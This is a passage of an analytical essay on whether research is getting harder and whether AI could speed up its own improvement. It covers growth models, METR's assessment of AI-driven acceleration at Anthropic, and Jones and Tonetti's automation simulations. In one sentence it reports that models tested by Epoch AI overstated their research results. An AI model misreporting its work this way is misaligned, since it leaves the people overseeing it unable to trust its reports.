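Part of the decline may come from a fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that it fell by 49% in the United States between 1960 and 2017. The share of workers in research tripled, mainly because many more people went to college, and the newcomers were on average less suited to the work. Ekerdt and Wu infer this from pay. For instance, people who moved out of research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were weaker than average.

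This decline should stop when the research share stops rising. Treating it as permanent overstates β, and Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. On Jones's figures, that would still be only about 0.6% a year, so the forecast remains pessimistic. The 49% is a rough figure because pay is an imperfect measure of research ability.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the forecast more directly. They matched patents to all private American firms with employees and found that patents, citations and breakthrough patents per dollar of research all rose between 1977 and 2017. Within a firm, a 10% increase in research spending went with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more at the end. Firms that gained patents also became more productive, and that link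 did not weaken. But growth from sources other than a firm's own patents declined, especially after 2002.

If Fort and colleagues are right, research still produces ideas as well as it used to, but something else is holding growth back. One possibility they raise is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. Their evidence is much more detailed than a national productivity figure, but patents cover only some ideas, and changes in law and business practice affect what firms patent. On either account, the economy now gets less growth from each unit of research, so the distinction matters less for forecasting growth than it may seem. But if they are right, more research alone may not fix the problem.

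The case studies also don't measure whether new fields make up for exhausted ones. Corn breeding may get harder every year while biologists open up new fields, just as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors. Testing this requires data on the whole economy, where the data are worst. Bloom and colleagues studied single products partly because some economists had defended a β of zero within each product line, arguing that the economy only seems to need more research because it makes more products. The case studies are good evidence against that argument.

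### Is invention itself slowing down?

Counting inventions avoids the problems of productivity statistics but has the same problems as milestone lists. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 events from a history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven a year per billion people, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

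Huebner counted innovations per head, so his result is compatible with faster progress overall. A yearly rate of seven innovations per billion people meant about four innovations in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. Everyone can use an invention, so the total matters more for technological growth than the number per head. His figures therefore suggest that innovation did not keep up with population. Bloom and colleagues found roughly the same for research effort.

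Ray Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary, a fair objection that also applies to Kurzweil's own milestone charts. The futurist John Smart suggested that much innovation now takes place inside machines and networks, where historians are unlikely to notice it, but this is hard to test. Some editors' lists show acceleration while Huebner's shows decline, so such lists are not much use for measuring the pace of change. Huebner also found that American patents per head had peaked in 1915, but by 2019 they had passed that level.

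Gordon compares inventions by their effect on people's lives. Between 1870 and 1970, American homes gained electricity, running water, indoor toilets, telephones and refrigerators, while cars replaced horses and antibiotics made many infections curable. He thinks progress since 1970 has been mostly in entertainment, communication and computing. By his figures, total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about a third of that from 1970 to 2014.

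The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Guzey and colleagues quote, objects that economists designed these statistics for "a steel-and-wheat economy". The statistics miss much of the value of free digital services, for example. But they also missed much of the value of clean water and antibiotics, so measurement error explains the slowdown only if it became much worse after 1970. Gordon makes a strong case that the middle of the twentieth century was exceptional, but his forecast is less convincing because a list of past inventions can't show what remains to be invented.

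A widely reported study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, published in *Nature* in 2023, seemed to show a decline in science as well. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their index of disruptiveness is 1 if later authors cite a work without citing its sources, as though it had made those sources obsolete, and −1 if they always cite both. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so the lower average partly reflects growth in the number of ordinary papers.

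*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to faulty records. If a paper's reference list is missing from a database, the database cannot show later papers citing the same sources, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. References are missing more often from older records, which makes old papers look more disruptive than they were.

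*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with a statistical model that controls for works without references. The model still shows a decline, but by 1965 it amounts to only about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the same model, having no recorded references raises a paper's score by 0.69, so a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the share of such papers would lower the average as much as the whole remaining decline up to 1965. An index this sensitive to missing data adds little to the evidence that invention is slowing.

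### Why harder research does not rule out acceleration

The evidence that percentage gains now take more research is fairly strong, but it does not rule out accelerating growth. In Jones's basic model, growth is steady because the number of researchers grows at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. If extra output could produce extra researchers, growth could speed up even with β above zero. That happened in Kremer's model before the demographic transition, when more food meant more people.

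Suppose an economy doubles its machines, workers and researchers. With γ at one third, the extra research eventually raises productivity by 26%. If production needs no other inputs, output rises to 2.52 times its old level. The economy then has more than twice as much to reinvest, so its percentage growth rate keeps rising with each round.

Suppose output also depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land, so that doubling the other inputs raises output by only 41%. With the 26% gain in productivity, output is 1.78 times its old level, which is less than double, so growth slows. Growth accelerates only if doubling the other inputs raises output by more than 59% before the gain from research.

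In rich countries today, people are the main input that extra output does not increase. Richer families do not have more children, and when output per person doubles, researchers' wages roughly double, so twice the research budget hires about the same number of researchers. Extra output can buy more machines, but doubling the machines alone raises output by only about a quarter. Jones points out that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas, because extra output could then buy more research.

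### What a shrinking population would do

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines what happens if the population shrinks permanently, as low birth rates suggest it might. If productivity is growing by 1% a year when the population begins to shrink by 1% a year, income per person eventually levels off at 60% to 90% above today's level. Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet", because living standards stagnate while the population falls towards zero.

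With a shrinking population, income levels off even if research does not get harder. If β is zero, it levels off at about 2.7 times its present level, because the researchers gradually disappear. If the population only stops growing, it continues to produce some new ideas and income has no ceiling. Over a century, though, the two cases are surprisingly close. In the earlier table, technology reaches 1.43 times its starting level with a shrinking research force and 1.59 times with a constant one. Most of the loss over that period comes from the research force no longer growing, and its decline matters more later.

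Jones argues that a shrinking population gains no lasting advantage from inheriting more machines and buildings per person. These wear out at a rate of 3% to 5% a year or more, much faster than the population is likely to shrink.

A larger share of people could also become researchers. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. In 2016 women were still less than 12% of American inventors, and China and India have many talented people who never get the chance to do research. If the share of people doing research worldwide quadrupled, to roughly the present American level, the number of researchers would rise by almost half over a century even if the population shrank by 1% a year. That is about 0.4% a year, which with β at 3 would support technological growth of only a little more than 0.1% a year. Better use of talent can therefore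 delay the slowdown but not restore the old rate of growth for long.

Birth rates might also recover. In Jones's model, parents have too few children because they ignore how new ideas benefit everyone else. Policy can correct this if it comes early enough, but after a long delay even the best policy may leave the economy stuck on the path to an empty planet.

Robin Hanson predicts that, unless human-level AI arrives first, innovation will nearly stop once the world's population and economy shrink. He expects it to resume only after groups that already have large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, have grown large enough to replace today's majority. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles about every 20 years. At that rate they would reach 8 billion in a little under 300 years. But few groups have kept such high birth rates for so long while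 growing richer. Even if the population recovered, innovation might not, because the Amish leave school at about 14.

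## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

If AI systems could do research, the supply of researchers would no longer depend on birth rates. A company with twice the revenue could buy twice as many chips and run twice as many copies of its best AI researcher. Those copies could also work on AI itself, with each generation of systems helping to build a better one. AI is already speeding up AI research at some leading companies, but it is much less clear whether each speed-up will keep leading to another.

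### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The argument shows that each machine could build a better successor, but not how much better. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. The improvements never stop, but no machine is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this quickly from one generation to the next.

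The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for machines of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
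3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step assumes that nothing like a catastrophe, a ban or a loss of interest gets in the way. The timing is loose, since Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

For the first premise, he points out that evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, since they can give a computer program more computing power or better training. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but having more of them doesn't produce anything smarter.

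The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next machine it designs will be at least 10% more intelligent again, and 25 such rounds would increase intelligence more than tenfold.

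In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad finds very little evidence for this thesis. Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing, who was a relatively small amount better at design than the average person, yet helped to create the computer. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

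Both objections are sound. The second is easier to answer, since the argument works equally well if it is about the ability to do AI research rather than general intelligence. Answering the first requires data on how quickly AI research gets harder.

### When harder ideas stop a runaway

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. One of his examples is drug research, where American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder whoever works on them.

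This is probably right, but whether it prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the problems get harder. In the earlier equation for new ideas, technology A grows at the rate c·R^λ·A^(−β), where R is research input and a larger β means that ideas get harder faster. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, R is proportional to A, and therefore

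growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates if the return r = λ/β is above 1. The return is how many times capability doubles for each doubling of research input. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

The table shows several returns for a system whose first doubling takes a year, with λ at 1.

| Return r | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes | Ten doublings, about 1,000-fold, take |
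|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 2 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

If r is 2, the equation reaches infinity after about three and a half years, and if r is 1.2, after about nine. If r is 0.8, it never reaches infinity, but it still gives a thousandfold gain in 25 years, which would transform AI. Whether r is above 1 is therefore crucial to the strong claim that progress will become infinite, but less important to the modest claim that its pace will change greatly.

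The return can vary widely, as Bloom and colleagues' figures show. If λ is 1, their β of 0.2 for Moore's law gives a return of 5, while their β of 3 for the whole American economy gives one third. Chip research got much harder, as Thorstad notes, but the chips improved far more. If researchers had improved as much as their chips did, the extra difficulty would hardly have mattered. Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing returns have a very large effect over many rounds of improvement. But the researchers' ability compounds too, so his argument holds only if the difficulty compounds faster.

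Estimates of the return to research on AI software fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho get about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose progress is unusually well recorded, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The data are not enough to determine whether the return for AI research is above or below 1, and it could also fall as software approaches any limits it has.

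Most of these estimates come from periods when the number of researchers and their computing power grew together. If research is half thinking and half running experiments, doubling the thinking alone increases the total input by 41%, and it takes two such increases to make a doubling. A field with a return of 1.5 when both inputs grow would then have a return of 0.75 from adding AI researchers without more chips for experiments. Much of the disagreement about a software-only explosion is therefore about how far researchers can replace experiments with better ideas, smaller tests or more careful choices.

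### Bottlenecks and hardware

Experiments are one example of what Thorstad calls bottlenecks. If 90% of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. New chip factories, power stations and mines will take time to build, whatever AI can do. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a year's progress into about five weeks, and the limit rises as AI takes over more of the process. Automating 99% of the work would allow a hundredfold speed-up.

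When AI speeds up programming, the other parts of research can become a bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but that doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there. Others at METR disagree with him, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI agents can easily write longer code for the same purpose, which would make the real gain smaller.

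Thorstad's last main objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he thinks few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

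His comparison is right, but it depends on the scale, as the two measures of chess strength showed. It also leaves out the simplest use of extra hardware, which is to run more copies of an AI. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none becomes smarter. The copies will duplicate some of one another's work, but the exponent λ in the growth equation already allows for that.

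OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than its models' rate of improvement. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents' working time rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent days per researcher each day. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimates 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and agents' working time began to rise in May, too recently to have affected most of OpenAI's average.

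### Feedback between fields

Progress in one field can also speed up research in another. Better AI software helps engineers to design chips, and better chips run more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these links in a model of semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find. In the model, research and automation in each sector raise the productivity of research in the others, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

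A simplified example with two sectors and invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each doubling of AI software makes research productive enough to produce another 0.9 doublings. Software alone then can't produce runaway growth, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to only 10 doublings. Now suppose each doubling of software also produces 0.2 doublings of technology in the rest of the economy. The 10 doublings of software produce 2 there, which grow to about 2.2 because each doubling in that sector produces another 0.1. If each of those adds 0.5 doublings of software through better and cheaper chips, software gains about 1.1 more doublings. That is slightly more than the single doubling that started the process, so each round is larger than the last and growth runs away.

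For two sectors, the condition is

a₁₂ × a₂₁ > (1 − a₁₁) × (1 − a₂₂)

where a₁₁ and a₂₂ are the sectors' effects on themselves, both below 1, and a₁₂ and a₂₁ their effects on each other. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If software's effect on itself were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the right side would be 0.45, and the links between the sectors would be much too weak. A little automation elsewhere can make the difference, but only when software is already close to the line.

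In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The result depends most on the full automation of software research, which the simulation assumes rather than predicts. It also depends on the assumed diminishing returns, which are hard to estimate from existing data, and on recent trends in AI remaining a good guide after machines replace people. The economic feedback assumes that spending on more machines produces more research, which is true only where machines can do the research. Davidson and colleagues find that a singularity still occurs despite bottlenecks if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough. If automation stalled while people still had to do a few essential tasks, those tasks could limit the overall rate of progress.

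### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. For eleven weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

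The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

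METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found an acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

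The doubling may be an overestimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons for caution: the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't examine most of the case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. There is good public evidence of some acceleration, but most of the evidence that AI caused it has not been published.

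Earlier forecasts were lower. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of METR's time horizons appear above, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's public account may also have lagged behind its models' progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

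### Why twice the progress takes much more than twice the research

A doubling of the rate of progress would imply a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how large in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She measures capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If each factor contributed half of past growth and compute keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency must grow three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If efficiency contributed two thirds, it must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this multiple.

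Cotra then assumes that researchers and computing power for experiments are equally important in finding better methods. On that assumption, researchers must become faster by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Because the faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her rough estimate for the present to about 10 times. This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff gave in informal polls, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. The agreement could also easily be a coincidence, since a different assumption about experiments would change Cotra's figure greatly.

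Other surveys give much lower numbers. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, and its speed by 3. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. A survey of people's own impressions can't distinguish a tenfold speed-up from a twofold one.

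Cotra's last adjustment implies that a one-time boost from AI would fade. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, and the return r and λ are both 1. If AI gave researchers a single boost that doubled this pace and then stayed the same size, half the acceleration would disappear in under five months because the remaining ideas would be harder. If Anthropic has kept up a doubled pace for a year, AI's contribution must have grown during that year.

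Cotra thinks that the contribution could keep growing and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

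AI's growing contribution does not prove that a runaway will follow. At present, AI's share of the work is rising because companies delegate more tasks to it, which can speed up progress even if the return is below 1. Once AI does all the work, companies have nothing more to delegate, and any further acceleration has to come from improvements in the AI itself. The table above applies only from that point on. A doubled pace in 2026 is therefore to be expected on the way to either an intelligence explosion or a large one-time gain.

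### What the agents can and can't do

OpenAI's figures suggest that full automation is some way off. Despite rapid gains, its agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. OpenAI estimates that success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to run finished models. The company warns that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

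Researchers still value the agents highly. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

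People still supplied most of the main ideas. The researchers who ran the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every important idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One researcher said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own at Anthropic either, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's findings in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

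In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results provide little evidence about whether models can invent one.

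This is the clearest evidence that current systems fall short of what Davidson and colleagues' simulation assumes. But it covers one method and a few models, and AI could still greatly speed up research by carrying out human ideas faster. OpenAI considers that its systems reached the level of a research intern by September 2026. It defines that level as carrying out well-specified tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

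Hardware has not shown the same acceleration. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The number of doublings a year has therefore halved, from about 2.6 to 1.3. If AI were already making chips easier to design and raising enough money to buy ever more of them, this growth rate should be rising. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still very fast, and one company can grow faster than the worldwide figure by taking a larger share. But any acceleration across the whole industry now has to come mainly from software.

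### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of a field where progress has already sped up abruptly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model made major news by disproving one conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946, about distances between points in a plane. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Later that month an OpenAI system refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science about how long a basic type of logic problem takes to solve. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it.

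One reason is that a proof can be checked with certainty and little effort. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then verifies every step. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code of this kind, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Developers can use the same check in training. It shows whether a model's answer is right without a human grader, so the model can practise on as many problems as developers can supply.

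A low success rate is also acceptable when answers are easy to check. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and made progress on 372 of them, or roughly one in eleven. That result is remarkable if a program can discard the failures, but much less useful if people have to read 4,000 plausible arguments to find the successes. Even a formal check confirms only that a proof is correct, not that the theorem is interesting or that its formal statement matches the original question.

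Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so more computing power turns directly into more attempts at a proof. Mathematicians had spent decades writing down precise questions that nobody could answer, and part of the burst came from working through this backlog. Eventually only the problems too hard for the current models will be left. New results lead to new questions, but somebody has to decide which are worth asking. The number of papers in one autumn is therefore poor evidence about the lasting rate of progress.

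Faster progress in mathematics does not necessarily lead to faster progress in AI either. Thorstad suggested that algorithms studied for decades might already be close to the best possible, leaving little for AI to improve. In October OpenAI published a method for multiplying whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than the minimum most experts had believed possible. The result weakens his argument in principle, but the saving is too small to speed up computers much. Runaway improvement would require results that make the next AI system substantially better at research.

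Some AI research resembles mathematics in that a program can measure the result. Epoch AI's test of invention, for example, had a numerical target, but the models had to try out their ideas in experiments, which take more computing power and time than checking a proof. Automatic tests can also check much of the code for running finished models, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at this kind of work only a quarter of the time, so easy checking helps but does not by itself make a task easy for AI.

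## How slow tasks limit the effect of fast ones on the economy

Faster research in mathematics or software would not automatically make the whole economy grow faster. A new house needs drawings, a permit, concrete and wiring, so an architect who worked a thousand times faster would barely change when the owners could move in. Economists call slow, essential tasks like the wiring weak links, because they limit total output however fast the other tasks become. Economists who expect only modest growth from AI usually think people will keep doing many of these tasks for decades, while those who take explosive growth seriously think machines could soon take over nearly all of them.

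### Output when every task is essential

Let Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the amounts of the different tasks, and Y total output. A standard formula for combining them is

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to the rest, firms use about σ% less of it relative to the rest. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and an unlimited amount of one task makes output unlimited. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as the amount of one task grows without limit, its term in the sum falls to zero and the other tasks keep output finite.

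The arithmetic is simplest at σ = 0.5, where ρ is −1. Suppose software accounts for 2% of all costs, and measure each quantity so that it now equals 1. Then

1/Y = 0.02/software + 0.98/everything else

If the amount of software doubles, the right-hand side falls to 0.99 and output rises by 1%. If software becomes free and unlimited, the right-hand side falls to 0.98 and output rises by 2%. The economy gains this 2% only once, and growth then returns to the rate at which everything else improves.

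More generally, if tasks that make up a share s of costs become unlimited, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to software and to all cognitive work, which they take to be about a third of the US economy.

| What becomes unlimited | Share of costs | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
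|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | one third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The formula holds the other tasks fixed, so it understates the long-run gain from cognitive work. If AI did all the accounting, accountants could move to other tasks. If all the freed workers and equipment were just as productive in the remaining tasks, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 78% instead of 19%. But few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the 19% figure is a better guide to the first years.

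The bottom row shows how strongly the results depend on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite a survey of earlier studies that puts the elasticity between machines and workers at about 0.3, and recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms that can automate further tasks replace workers more easily than the fixed formula allows.

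Income from computers also points to a low σ. It rose from about 3.7% of US business output to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, buyers would have spent a growing share of their money on it. This is good evidence about past computers, but they could do fewer kinds of work than today's AI, and the series mostly predates the boom in AI data centres.

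Weak links can raise the pay of people whose work AI partly takes over. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

### Seventy years of automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, writes essays or inverts matrices much better than one in 1950.

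To measure how many tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated them. Across US private business, the automated share of tasks was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti use this rate to separate the sources of growth. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, which raises the productivity of labour by 1.7/(1 − σ), or about 2.4% a year. They estimate that the productivity of labour grew by 2.3% a year, so all other sources combined, including people getting better at their tasks, contributed roughly nothing. Total factor productivity still rose by 1.2% a year. Improving machines must account for that rise, and Jones and Tonetti calculate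 that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

They then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have dropped almost to zero, instead of reaching 42% in 2023, and further improvements to them would have added almost nothing to output. They calculate that stopping new automation in 1950 would have removed at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023.

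The general conclusion is convincing, but the 87% depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have shrunk without further automation. A bigger worry is ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half as high, the machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti also lowered their estimate of the machines' lead across the industries they studied, from at least 5 points in their January draft to at least 3 in March. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

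### Two simulated futures

To make projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output funds more research.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at the rate found for private business as a whole. Annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with constant 2% growth. In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The slides Jones presented in May give slightly higher numbers for the slow simulation and 13% growth by 2040 for the fast one.

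The simulations differ so much because the feedback is close to a threshold in one and far above it in the other. Its strength, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ, is approximately

Φ = (yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate. For private business, Φ is (0.5% + 2.4%)/3%, or just under 1. For the computer industry, where machines took over about 4% of the remaining tasks each year, it is about 2.

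With population growth (n) of 1% a year and the more exact Φ of 0.95, growth in the slow simulation approaches 19% a year, though only after a very long time. That would meet the modest form of the singularity hypothesis, in which growth rises about tenfold. But the figure deserves little confidence, because a Φ of 0.90 would give only 9%, and growth would stop in the long run if the population stopped growing. World population will probably peak this century, so the assumption that it grows by 1% a year forever is harder to defend than any of the assumptions about AI.

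In both simulations, long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow simulation, the two cases look the same for the next 75 years.

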